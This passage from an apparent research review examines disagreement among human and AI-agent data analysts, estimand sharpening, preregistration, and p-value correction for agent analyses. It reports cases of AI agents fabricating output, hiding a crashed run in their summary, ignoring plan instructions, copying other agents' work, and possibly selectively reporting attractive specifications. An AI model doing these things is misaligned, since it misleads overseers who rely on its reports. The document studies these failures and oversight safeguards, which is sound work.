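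Of the five top reports on trading volume, two measured it in shares, two in dollars and one in number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had started with dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had started with shares switched to dollars. Agents that ended up with the same measure now agreed almost perfectly, but the overall range stayed at 10.69. On market efficiency, the range more than doubled because many agents adopted the variance ratio from the top reports but calculated it differently.

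Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the reports rather than evaluating them. The swap on trading volume is good evidence for this, since the same five reports can hardly have shown both that measuring volume in shares is better than measuring it in dollars and the reverse. But the prompt may have encouraged this by telling the agents that these reports had received the highest ratings and asking for another revised version, which an agent could read as a request to change something. AI reviewers had picked the five reports, and Gao and Xiao did not test whether the reviewers favoured their own models' habits.

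### Fixed estimands and identical prompts

Several of Gao and Xiao's questions had more than one reasonable reading. Bertran and colleagues removed much of this ambiguity by telling every agent which quantity to estimate as well as which hypothesis to test. They used two Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. One task reused the soccer data on red cards. Another used data from a randomised trial to test whether AI assistance slows programmers down. A third used American election surveys to test whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views that fit their political label more closely.

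On the TV news task, estimates from analyses that passed a validity check still ranged from negative to positive. The agents differed in how many covariates they included, which regression they ran, how they calculated standard errors and how they combined survey years. Some of these runs used prompts that leaned for or against the hypothesis, but p-values also varied widely under the neutral prompt. On the soccer and programming tasks, models given the same prompt could differ considerably in how often they declared the hypothesis supported.

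Some of the raw disagreement between AI analysts comes from faulty analyses. Under the neutral prompt, the validity check rejected 23% of runs for faults such as inventing output or estimating the wrong quantity. The rate was 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Unchecked runs can therefore make defensible disagreement look larger than it is.

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tested how much results vary between identical runs. They used six models from three companies and ran each configuration ten times, for 480 attempts. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. At a temperature of zero, a model should almost always pick the most likely word, but repeated runs still sometimes gave different results.

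The task was similar to one a junior analyst might be given. The models had to combine 12 years of public appointment records from the Canadian province of New Brunswick, identify people whom the government had reappointed, calculate reappointment rates for each department and year, and run a regression of those rates on the number of appointments. The results fell into clusters, which Cui and Alexander attribute mainly to data preparation. To identify a reappointment, for example, the code has to decide which of a person's records came first, and different scripts ordered tied records differently. Scripts also differed in whether they kept records with no department name. Few analysts would mention such steps in a report, so readers would not know that the result depended on them.

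The estimated slopes varied in size and even in sign, but most runs led to the same conclusion as a human analyst's, that there was no statistically significant relationship. A few would have suggested that there was one. The conditions were less favourable than in ordinary use, because the models could not inspect their results and revise their code, and Cui and Alexander had to turn off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning to set its temperature.

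### Are agents less varied than human teams?

*AI "Errors"* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) made the most direct comparison with human analysts. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same six hypotheses and instructions that Menkveld's human teams had received, and collected 158 runs. The trading data were confidential, so the model saw only a description of them. The researchers' system ran the model's code locally and returned any error messages so that the model could fix the code.

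The next table compares how spread out the two sets of estimates are, in percentage points per year. The middle 80% leaves out the highest and lowest tenth of each set.

| Hypothesis about | Middle half, agents | Middle half, humans | Middle 80%, agents | Middle 80%, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 4.2 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Realised spread | 8.4 | 7.5 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Clients' share of volume | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
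| Clients' realised spread | 5.9 | 5.9 | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 4.1 | 0.8 | 120.2 | 2.5 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 4.5 | 21.4 | 11.5 | 248.5 |

Huang and colleagues describe the agents' estimates as generally less dispersed. The difference is clearest away from the centre, where the agents' range was narrower on five of the six hypotheses, compared with only three for the middle half of the estimates.

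The agents' choices varied much less than the human teams' did. When testing market efficiency, all 158 runs fitted a straight-line trend. Only 36% of human teams did this, and most averaged the relative change from one period to the next. About a third of the human teams removed or adjusted outliers, and about a quarter dropped the opening and closing periods of the trading day, but no agent did either.

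A narrower range of results can be an improvement. Huang and colleagues trace many of the most extreme human results on market efficiency to teams that averaged relative changes in daily data. Such averages can show growth where there is none. A quantity that alternates between 100 and 50 changes by −50% and +100%, an average of +25% a day. The agents avoided this problem because none of them used relative changes.

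But agents' estimates can fall in a narrow range and still centre on a different value from the human ones. Huang and colleagues recalculated every estimate from a standard list of choices to remove the effect of differences in coding style. On market efficiency, the agents' median was then +3.5% a year and the human median was −4.8%. They call this "precision without alignment". The human median may not be right, and they take no position on which group was closer to the truth.

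The hypothesis about clients' use of market orders is an odd exception. It was one of the simplest to test, yet the agents' estimates were far more spread out than the humans'. In the recalculated estimates, the middle half of the agents' results shrank to a single value, so the extra spread probably came from something the standard list did not cover, such as an unlisted choice or a coding error.

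Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) reached a different view of AI diversity in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They had 20 runs of Claude Code (on Opus 4.7) and 20 of Codex (on GPT-5.5) repeat the experiment on immigration and support for social policy, and compared them with 20 randomly chosen human teams from the original study. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, Codex 359 and the human teams 342. Under a neutral prompt, 2 of the 20 Claude Code runs and 3 of the 20 Codex runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

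Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams and that Claude Code exceeded it. However, the number of specifications is a poor measure of how differently analysts think, because one thorough analyst can run 50 variations on a single idea. The researchers also compared specifications directly using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of choices two specifications share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one specification contains choices A, B and C and another contains B, C and D, they share two of four choices, so their similarity is 0.5.

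| Pairs of specifications | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Human and human | about 0.45 |
| Claude Code and Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Codex and Codex | 0.70 |
| Claude Code and human | 0.38 |
| Codex and human | 0.45 |
| Claude Code and Codex | 0.55 |

By this measure, Claude Code was about as varied as the human teams, but Codex was much more uniform. The agents also varied on different choices than the human teams did. Half of the Claude Code runs used the 13 countries from the study that the human teams had been asked to reproduce, compared with a quarter of those teams. But Claude Code's main specification put the stock and flow of immigrants into the same model, which none of the 342 human specifications did. No agent specification exactly matched a human one across 174 coded choices, but Breznau and colleagues had found that no two human teams made the same major decisions either.

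These studies conflict partly because they counted analyses differently. Huang and colleagues, like Gao and Xiao, asked for one estimate per hypothesis, so both studies measured how much agents' preferred analyses differed. Alizadeh and colleagues counted every specification in a run, which also favours agents that do many robustness checks. The tasks and tools also differed. GPT-5.2 wrote code for data it could not see, while the immigration agents could explore the files, install software and search the web.

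Agents in the same experiment can agree on one analytical choice and differ on another. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a straight-line trend, perhaps partly because the instructions asked for an average change per year. But 58% measured efficiency by autocorrelation and 42% by the variance ratio, a more even split than the 37% to 63% among Menkveld's human teams.

### Why agreement between copies is weak evidence

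Suppose an analyst has a 20% chance of making a particular mistake. If five analysts work independently, the chance that they all make it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so a shared answer would be good evidence that they had avoided it. Now suppose the five are copies of one AI model, and there is a 20% chance that training gave the model a habit that causes the mistake in every run. The chance that all five copies are wrong is then 20%, the same as for a single copy, so their agreement is no evidence that they avoided the mistake.

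Copies of a model do vary in practice, so extra runs usually add some information. They help reveal an error that occurs in one run out of ten, but they are much less useful for revealing a tendency like the one that led every Opus agent to the variance ratio.

In Gao and Xiao's later paper, a shared preference among Codex agents hid the ambiguity of the stock market task. Of the 35 Codex agents given the task, 34 measured trading volume in shares. The interquartile range of the Codex results on that question was only 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. An overseer who had used only Codex would have seen near-unanimous agreement that trading had declined. The one Codex agent that used dollar volume found growth of 5.8% a year, close to the Claude agents' result for the same measure.

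Agents can also all omit the same check. Measuring either the realised spread or trade-by-trade price impact requires working out whether the buyer or the seller started each trade. The data do not record this, so analysts usually infer it from prices. Gao and Xiao note that a common way of doing so performs poorly for a fund that trades as fast as SPY. None of the 150 agents checked how accurate its inferences were, so when 99% of them settled on the trade-by-trade measure of price impact, their agreement depended on an unverified step.

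Copies of a model can also agree because their training data included the same published result. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, for example, some agents recalled the published soccer findings.

Using models from different companies helps, and Cui and Alexander recommend at least two providers. For the quoted spread, the median Claude and Codex estimates were almost identical, at a decline of about 6.2% a year. That is more reassuring than the same agreement within one model. But models from different companies are not fully independent either. In the immigration experiment, the Claude Code and Codex specifications were more similar to each other than either set was to the human ones.

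Disagreement between copies of an agent is often more informative than agreement. When agents with the same training and instructions reach opposite answers, and nobody can find an error in their work, the question probably leaves an important choice open. Gao and Xiao suggest that the spread between AI agents is a plausible lower limit on the spread between human researchers, because humans would disagree about the same choices and about others too. They had no human results on their own questions to test this, and Huang and colleagues found a case where it does not hold. On clients' use of market orders, the middle half of the agents' estimates covered a range about five times as wide as the middle half of the human teams' estimates.

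## The view that a sharper question would remove the disagreement

The AI agents that reached different answers on whether stock trading had grown did not really disagree, because some measured trading in shares and others in dollars. Many-analysts experiments may be full of such cases. If the organisers ask a vague question, analysts will answer different versions of it, and their answers will look like conflicting estimates of the same quantity. The remedy would be to state the estimand before the analysis begins.

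The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl made this argument about the soccer study in 2021. They also disputed the evidence of ideological bias in the immigration experiment.

### Four questions about red cards

Auspurg and Brüderl read the soccer teams' reports and found at least four interpretations of the task. Some teams took it literally and compared the rates of red cards for dark-skinned and light-skinned players. Most took it as a question about discrimination, which requires comparing players who are alike in everything relevant except skin tone. Others looked for the best predictors of red cards and checked whether skin tone was among them. Still others deliberately used unorthodox methods to widen the range of findings.

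The literal answer and the discrimination answer can be very different, as an invented example shows. Suppose defenders get 6 red cards per 1,000 matches and attackers get 3, whatever their skin tone. Dark-skinned players spend two thirds of their matches in defence, and light-skinned players spend one third. Dark-skinned players then get 5 red cards per 1,000 matches and light-skinned players get 4, so the literal answer is that dark-skinned players get 25% more. The discrimination answer is that there is no discrimination, because players in the same position get red cards at the same rate.

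The question also determines which variables an analyst should leave out. Goals scored may help predict red cards, but a player who is sent off has less time to score, so goals are partly a consequence of red cards. Adjusting for goals would distort a comparison meant to detect discrimination.

Most of the reports did not state which question the team was answering, so Auspurg and Brüderl could not reliably sort the teams into groups. Instead they picked the question about discrimination and ran a multiverse analysis, running every specification they considered defensible and looking at the whole distribution of results. A player's age, height and weight could each be left out, entered as a straight line or entered as a curve. There were also three options for position, three for club or country and two for the share of matches won, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 models.

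| | 29 soccer teams | 486 models of one question |
|---|---|---|
| Median odds ratio | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| Standard deviation of the odds ratios | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Estimates above 1 | Most | All |
| Statistically significant | 69% | 68% |

The estimates became much more alike, but the standard deviations exaggerate the change, because two teams with odds ratios near 2.9 account for most of the standard deviation of 0.45. A better comparison uses the ten teams that Auspurg and Brüderl were certain had asked about discrimination. These were real analysts making their own choices, and their estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10.

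The last row of the table, however, shows that about a third of the models still did not reach significance, almost the same share as among the teams. An overseer who received a single report with a yes-or-no verdict would therefore have been no safer with the sharper question.

The 486 models also vary only in ways that two people thought of and approved. LMU Munich's *New Publication*, a summary of Auspurg and Brüderl's later work, describes an advantage of many-analysts studies, which is that no single author or small group decides which choices are defensible. Auspurg and Brüderl also acknowledged that their models left out coding errors and differences in data preparation, so real analysts would probably have differed more.

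### A precise question that the data cannot answer

Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart make the general case for a sharper question in *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021). They argue that researchers should first state the theoretical estimand, the quantity they want to know, precisely and without reference to any statistical model. Researchers should then link it to an empirical estimand, a quantity that the available data could reveal, and choose an estimation method only after that.

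In the soccer study, the theoretical estimand might be how much a player's chance of a red card would change if the referee saw the same behaviour from someone with a different skin tone. The empirical estimand would be the difference in red cards between players of different skin tones who share a position, an age and so on. The two are equal only if those players also behave alike on the pitch, which researchers cannot establish by choosing a different regression.

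Auspurg and Brüderl tested how much their result depended on this assumption. A typical estimate would lose its statistical significance if an unmeasured factor had a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards. The exact number of minutes played could be such a factor, since the data included only the number of matches. They also found that players with darker skin received fewer yellow cards, which is hard to reconcile with a general bias among referees. They thought it fairly likely that better data would make the effect disappear.

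All 486 models estimated an effect in the direction of discrimination, but the researchers who ran them doubted that there was any. An AI analyst given the same precise question could report that all the models agreed on the direction of the effect, get every number right, and still mislead its overseer by leaving out the weakness they shared.

### Were the experiments too pessimistic?

In *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science* (2024), Auspurg and Brüderl extended their criticism to other experiments. They argue that a many-analysts study must identify where the variation comes from, give analysts incentives like those of ordinary research, and combine the results with a proper meta-analysis. In their view, some recent studies did these things badly and made science look less credible than it is.

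The soccer study gives some support to the point about incentives. Many teams said they would never have submitted their findings to a journal. Some were short of time or had computers that overheated, so they used methods they considered flawed. But journals often prefer significant results, so ordinary incentives could also make published estimates look more alike by leaving the rest unpublished.

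Suppose 29 teams analyse the same matches and each report a standard error of 0.10. An ordinary meta-analysis would wrongly treat their results as 29 independent samples and shrink the standard error of the average to about 0.02 (0.10/√29), which understates the uncertainty. Merely displaying the range of estimates may overstate it. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) proposes a method that counts the information in the dataset at most once and estimates the disagreement between analysts separately.

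The organisers of the original experiments have partly accepted the criticism. Brian Nosek, who co-authored the soccer study, shared the 2021 reanalysis on Twitter as a critique of "interpretations" of that study, according to posts collected by Altmetric. In Live Science's *Underneath most scientific findings may lie a hidden 'universe of uncertainty'*, Nate Breznau said the hypothesis in the immigration experiment was "probably too vague" to produce a concrete answer and that a more specific question might do better.

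However, vagueness does not obviously explain the immigration results. Teams that measured immigration as a stock were asking a different question from teams that measured it as a flow, so if vagueness were the cause, this choice should have helped to predict their estimates. But the choices coded in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* predicted very little. If combinations of choices mattered more, it would be hard to know which words in the question to make more precise.

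### Economists with tighter and tighter instructions

A direct test is to give the same analysts a looser task and then a tighter one. Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, did this with 146 teams, partly in response to Auspurg and Brüderl. The teams estimated how much eligibility for DACA raised the probability of working full time. DACA is an American programme that began in 2012 and gave work permits to some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children.

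Even in the first stage, the task was fairly precise. The organisers specified the population (people of Mexican ethnicity born in Mexico and living in the United States), the outcome (usually working at least 35 hours a week) and the years of interest (2013 to 2016), but each team chose its own research design. In the second stage, the organisers also defined the group affected by the policy and a comparison group, and told the teams to compare how employment had changed in the two. In the third stage, they also supplied a cleaned dataset with the groups already marked.

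| | Free choice of design | Design fixed | Design and cleaned data fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate (percentage points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Interquartile range of estimates | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Same range, giving precise estimates more weight | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Interquartile range of sample sizes | 295,187 | 29,144 | Almost 0 |
| Statistically significant | 78% | 60% | 64% |

Fixing the design made the samples far more alike, but the estimates spread slightly further apart. Fixing the data as well brought the estimates closer together than they were at the start. None of the changes in variance was statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that either step makes much difference to the spread of the estimates.

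Huntington-Klein and Portner attribute the poor result in the second stage largely to teams that did not follow the prescribed design exactly. At most a third of them matched the definition of the affected group exactly. Some included people who had arrived at age 16, although the rule was under 16. Four teams apparently misread a code in the data and included non-veterans where the instructions said veterans. Teams that matched the definition exactly tended to get larger estimates, closer to those of the third stage.

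This partly restores the case for sharper questions, because the instructions seem to have worked better for those who followed them. But a precise instruction does not ensure a precise analysis, so an overseer still needs someone to check the code against the definition.

The comparison between stages is also imperfect. The organisers accidentally left one eligibility rule out of the first task, so the second task had a slightly different target and an extra rule to get wrong. The prescribed design also used much smaller samples, in which small decisions can move an estimate further. The interquartile range was about five times the median standard error in the first stage, about three times in the second and about one and a half times in the third. By that measure, agreement improved at every step, though Huntington-Klein and Portner caution that such ratios fall partly because smaller samples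 have larger standard errors.

Even in the third stage, when teams used the same cleaned data and the same design, their estimates ranged from a fall of 81 percentage points to a rise of 65. The extremes are almost certainly mistakes, perhaps in the reporting, since the organisers relied on numbers that teams entered in a survey. The disagreement over significance is harder to dismiss, because choices of estimation method, survey weights and standard errors accounted for about a third of the variation in whether a team found a significant effect.

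### Can AI agents follow a written method?

Researchers can test how much of an analysis a written description determines by giving fresh copies of an AI agent different amounts of information. Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 coefficients from the published study on which the immigration experiment was based. They compared five levels of information, from little more than the data and the research question to the complete original materials.

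With the original code, both agents reproduced all the results exactly. Without it, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of them on average. Codex matched about 1% from the description of the methods, and 39% when it had fuller information about the models. The test was strict, because the odds ratio, the z-score and the significance marker all had to agree to the published precision.

The broad findings were easier to recover. From the published methods section alone, Claude Code got both the sign and the significance right for 69% of the coefficients and Codex for 78%, which left between a fifth and a third with a different sign or significance. Both exceeded 91% when they had details of the statistical models.

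Alizadeh and colleagues traced the persistent numerical errors they inspected mainly to gaps in the published description. Neither the original paper nor its supplement described four choices made in the original code: what to do with people whose household income was recorded as 999,996 (a code for "no answer"), how to classify the employment of people outside the labour force, how to group the education codes, and which country to use as the baseline. Different runs made these choices differently, and the number of respondents varied by up to about 1,000 for a single outcome.

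*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a larger test. The test used 48 social science papers whose results human checkers had already reproduced. One AI model extracted a description of the methods from each paper and blanked out the numbers in its tables. Agents then received the description, the data and the empty tables, but not the paper or its code. Withholding the results was necessary because agents in early versions had often copied them when they could see them.

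The three best agents got the sign of a coefficient right more than 85% of the time, and more than 70% of their estimates fell within the original 95% confidence interval. Kohler and colleagues attributed most of the failures to incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers, and fewer to agents misunderstanding or ignoring the descriptions. An AI model made these attributions by comparing the original code with the agent's, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Poor documentation also hinders human researchers. LMU Munich's *Improving reproducibility of social science research* describes an attempt to reproduce 699 results from 100 randomly chosen articles. Incomplete or poorly documented materials prevented reproduction of 23% of the results.

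Bertran and colleagues found a case in which the written description of an analysis was enough to reproduce its conclusion. They gave AI agents one human team's documented specification from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the human team's, and the choices the team had left undocumented did not change the conclusion. This is encouraging, but it covers only one specification applied to one famous dataset.

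When agents follow one team's specification, they adopt that team's decisions about whom to include and what to adjust for. Their agreement shows that the team described its method clearly, but it provides almost no evidence that the method was right, because the agents had little opportunity to choose another.

### What a fixed estimand leaves open

Bertran and colleagues still saw widely varying estimates after fixing the estimand, because an estimand leaves much of the analysis unspecified. Analysts who agree on what they want to know must still decide which records to keep, how to measure each concept and how to calculate the uncertainty.

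Sometimes the data cannot represent the estimand exactly. DACA required people to have lived in the United States since 15 June 2007, but the survey recorded only their year of arrival. In the second stage of the economists' experiment, 44 teams required arrival before 2007, while 58 also accepted arrivals during that year. The first rule wrongly excludes people who came in the spring, and the second wrongly includes people who came in the autumn. The choice made little difference to the estimates here, but a more precise question would not have settled it.

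A fixed estimand doesn't prevent selective reporting either, because an AI analyst can run many specifications that fit the overseer's definition and report only the most attractive result. The definition does make some other failures easier to catch. If the overseer asked about everyone who enrolled in the training course, an estimate based only on those who stayed is plainly the wrong quantity.

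To ask a sharper question, the overseer must know what to ask for, and they may not notice an ambiguity until analysts give conflicting answers. Running several AI analysts costs little and can reveal such ambiguities. But by then the overseer has seen the answers and can sharpen the question to favor the one they prefer.

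## The view that analysts should commit before they see results

Supporters of commitment want analysts to choose their method before they know the result, just as an overseer can write down the question in advance so that they can't change it later to favour a particular answer. Their argument applies to honest analysts too, because a plan also guards against the problem that Gelman and Loken described, in which a sincere researcher runs only one test but would have run another if the data had been different.

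### Ways to commit

The company with the training course could preregister its study by filing a dated statement in a public registry that it will test whether training raises the pass rate. It could not then claim to have been interested in job satisfaction all along, but its analyst could still choose whether to count workers who left before the test. A pre-analysis plan is more detailed and names the outcomes, the rules for cleaning the data and the statistical model. If the plan says that people who leave before the test count as not having passed, the analyst cannot drop them after noticing that 20 trained workers have left.

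Even when researchers commit to a plan, a journal can still reject the study because the result is dull. In a registered report, peer reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before the researchers run the study. The researchers then have much less to gain from a significant result.

A plan that covers every surprise in the data is hard to write. Blinded analysis lets the analyst look at the data before choosing how to analyze it, but someone else hides the part that would reveal the result. At the company, a colleague could shuffle the labels "trained" and "untrained". The analyst would see that 25 workers had left, but not that 20 of them had taken the course. After deciding how to treat leavers and finishing the script, the analyst would run it once with the true labels.

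Another option is to lock away part of the data. The analyst explores the rest freely, picks one analysis and runs it once on the held-out part. An analyst who runs 20 independent tests for effects that do not exist will probably find a significant one, but the best result has only a 5% chance of being significant in the held-out data too. However, the final test uses less data, so it is more likely to miss a real effect. If a test on the full dataset would detect an effect 80% of the time, the same test on half the data would detect it only about 51% of the time.

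### Why an early choice keeps a p-value valid

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, write the argument for commitment as a pair of conditions. Call the data D, an analysis q and its p-value p_q(D), and suppose that the effect q tests for does not exist. If the analyst fixed q without reference to the data, a valid p-value falls at or below any threshold α no more often than α:

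Pr(p_q(D) ≤ α) ≤ α

With α at 0.05, no more than 5% of datasets would produce a false alarm. But an overseer sees the p-value for q only when the analyst has chosen to report q. If Q is the analysis that the analyst ends up choosing, the overseer needs a different guarantee:

Pr(p_q(D) ≤ α | Q = q) ≤ α

The vertical bar means "given that", so this condition covers only the datasets on which the analyst would choose q. If the choice is independent of the data, those datasets are no different from the rest, and the second condition follows from the first. If the choice depends on the results, the second condition can fail even though the first holds.

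Gunsilius and his co-authors give an example with two possible analyses. The agent chooses the first with probability 1 − p, where p is its p-value. So it chooses that analysis 99% of the time when p is 0.01 and 10% of the time when p is 0.90. If there is no effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses the analysis half the time overall. It chooses it 97.5% of the time, on average, when p is at or below 0.05. The false-alarm rate among the results it reports is therefore:

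0.05 × 0.975 / 0.5 = 0.0975

This fairly mild preference for good-looking results almost doubles the rate of false alarms.

Commitment removes this kind of selection, but it does not make two analysts agree. One company analyst could register a plan to count everyone, and another a plan to count only those who stayed. Both could follow their plans and report valid p-values, and their estimates would still point in opposite directions. The teams in the immigration experiment also reached conflicting conclusions, even though each had submitted a plan first.

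A plan can also contain a mistake. If the company registers the comparison among stayers, the p-value will be valid, but the comparison still won't show whether training helps.

### How well preregistration has worked for people

Economists often register a trial without a detailed plan, so registration alone can be compared with registration plus a plan. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. They counted a trial as preregistered if its researchers had registered it before it ended.

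One method was to look at results close to the 5% significance threshold. If researchers push results over the threshold, there should be too many just past it and too few just short of it. Preregistered trials had about as many results just past the threshold as other trials did. But among preregistered trials, the share just past it was about 10 percentage points lower for those with a pre-analysis plan.

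They also estimated how many times likelier a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one.

| Type of trial | Articles | Advantage of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 times |
| Preregistered | 83 | 1.65 times |
| Preregistered without a plan | 39 | 2.09 times |
| Preregistered with a plan | 44 | 1.38 times |

These results suggest that registration alone achieves little and that a detailed plan helps, but the evidence for plans is not strong. The difference near the threshold appeared at the 5% level but not at the 10% level, and trials with plans did not differ significantly from trials that were not preregistered. Researchers also chose whether to write a plan, and careful researchers may be more likely to write one. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might not hold if journals required plans. They call their comparison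 of trials with and without plans exploratory because it was not in their own study's plan.

Part of the problem is that researchers don't always report the outcomes they registered. In the 83 preregistered articles, about a third of the estimates were for outcomes that the registration had not described. Only 40 articles kept entirely to registered outcomes, while 35 mixed registered and unregistered ones and 8 reported no registered outcomes. Vague registrations were slightly easier to keep to, since researchers who register "health outcomes" rather than "incidence of cardiac arrest" can report almost any medical measure.

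Published articles can also omit registered outcomes. Brodeur and colleagues cite Franco and co-authors, who studied preregistered survey experiments. About 40% of the published studies did not report all the experimental conditions, and about 70% did not report all the outcomes in the questionnaire.

Departing from the plan can improve an analysis, for example when far more people drop out than expected, but readers need to know about it. Many psychology journals expect researchers to report departures in the article, but economics has no such norm.

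Brodeur and colleagues cite a study of psychology by Scheel and co-authors, which found that registered reports lead researchers to report more results that go against their hypotheses. We would expect this if the usual system hides such results, although researchers might also choose registered reports for hypotheses they are less sure of.

### Who must hold the data and the record

A plan registered before a trial begins must be older than the trial's data. But an AI analyst usually receives existing data and can finish an analysis in minutes. A user could have an agent try 30 models in the morning, register the best one at noon and run it again in the afternoon. The plan's date would be genuine and the code would reproduce the result, but the p-value would be as misleading as if there had been no plan.

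An advance plan restricts an AI analyst only if someone else controls access to the data. The overseer, or a custodian acting for the overseer, could give the agent a description of the variables and release the file only after accepting a plan. The custodian needs to keep the record of runs where neither the agent nor its user can edit it, or either of them could delete a disappointing attempt and register a new plan. Separate storage also matters for blinding and held-out data, because an agent that can search the whole machine may find what is hidden. Some agents in Gao and Xiao's trial runs found and copied other agents' work.

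Committing to an analysis before seeing the results is in one respect easier for an AI agent than for a person. A researcher who has looked at the data cannot forget them, but a language model keeps no memory between sessions unless the software saves notes for it. The data's custodian can therefore start a new session in which the model has not seen the data.

A fresh copy may still have learned about a famous dataset in training. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the data from a well-known study of minimum wages by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, without naming the study. The model mentioned Card and Krueger in 18.7% of sessions, and in 10.6% after the researchers disguised the variable names, places and years. If a model has learned the published answer, its plan is not independent of the data, even if the custodian has done everything right.

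### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

The timing problem is especially bad when a language model produces the data, for example by labelling thousands of texts. A researcher who dislikes the result can reword the prompt and have new labels within minutes. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register the prompt, the settings, the analysis and a precise rule for which future models qualify. The researchers then run the study on the first qualifying model to be released, so they cannot have tuned the prompt on it beforehand.

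They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers, using 20 models from four companies and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In the first task, the models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The researchers assumed none were, because the reviews predate widely available language models. In the second, the models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories, which was the later day about half the time. A combination counted as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to pick the later day at least 53% of the time.

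Most hacks did not work on the next model. They failed in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries. The researchers then preregistered the experiment in March 2026, as they had advised others to do. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven combinations had worked as hacks on the previous model, but only one of them also worked on Grok 4.20.

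The diary result is less impressive than it looks. A model that guessed at random would pick the later day at least 53 times out of 100 about 31% of the time, so about 69% of its hacks would disappear in a second round of guessing. Thomas and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold to catch small shifts, and note that an ordinary significance test would require 59%. Much of the 72.7% may therefore reflect chance results that did not recur, rather than prompts that biased one model but not the next. Committing in advance is still worthwhile, because a researcher who tries many prompts will tend to pick the luckiest.

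Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of only about 10 days for the next qualifying model. The protocol did not seem to hide real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the later day had fewer calories more often, the next model detected the difference about as often as a second run of the same model did.

A dishonest researcher could privately register many versions and mention only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that this is a weakness of preregistration in general and that registries have some defences. The registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF eventually makes every registration public. These defences will matter more as agents make plans quick to write, since an agent could write 20 plans that differ enough to pass a duplicate check.

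The protocol helps only when the model's own output is the data. The company's test results are the same whichever model analyses them, so a new model that ran the registered script would get the same p-value as the old one.

### Does the agent do what the plan says?

Commitment also assumes that the analyst carries out the plan. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), researchers in London tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and data on patients treated for a common eye disease at Moorfields Eye Hospital. They had a published analysis of the same data to check against. Across 27 runs, the agent only proposed research questions in 9, wrote a plan and carried it out in 9, and carried out a plan written by the researchers in 9.

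All nine of the agent's own plans chose suitable statistical methods, but a good plan did not predict correct code. The two best plans led to the worst analyses. In one, the agent planned to treat eyesight at the start of treatment as a continuous measure, but its script treated it as a set of categories and crashed. The agent then reported results from a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash. In the other, the agent planned to leave the number of injections out of the model, but its code included it. The least detailed plan came with the most accurate code for deciding which eyes to include.

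Some errors recurred across runs. In seven of the nine runs, the agent left out 184 of the 5,978 eyes that belonged in the first analysis. The researchers traced six of these cases to code that used "greater than" where it needed "greater than or equal to". An overseer who compared those seven runs would have seen the same wrong number in each.

Giving the agent the researchers' own plan fixed most of the errors about which eyes to include. The plan also contained an instruction to leave out the number of injections, with the reason, yet all eight completed runs included it. In the published analysis, each extra five letters a patient could read on the eye chart at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by 43%. Four of the eight runs produced figures between 22% and 26%, and the other four came close to 43%.

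This was a small pilot with one dataset and a model that newer ones have since surpassed. Gunsilius and colleagues had far better results with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna on a simpler task. They gave it a menu of 108 regressions on the immigration data and a rule for choosing which one to report, and it followed the rule in every one of nearly 2,000 runs. Picking from a menu leaves less room for coding errors than turning a written plan into code, so an overseer should still compare the code with the plan line by line. Relying on the agent's summary would be risky, because in the eye study it left out a crash.

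### Correcting the p-value afterwards

A plan that settles everything in advance also prevents the agent from exploring the data, which is one of the main reasons to use an agent. Gunsilius and colleagues make this objection to full preregistration and to held-out data. They propose letting the agent explore, then measuring how much its choice of analysis depended on the results and correcting the p-value accordingly. This is possible because an agent can start again from the same prompt with slightly different data. It would be impossible with a human analyst, who remembers the first attempt.

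The correction depends on a number called λ (lambda). Suppose the agent reports analysis q with a p-value of u. Then λ compares how often the agent chooses q on datasets where its p-value is u or lower with how often it chooses q overall:

λ = Pr(agent chooses q | p ≤ u) / Pr(agent chooses q)

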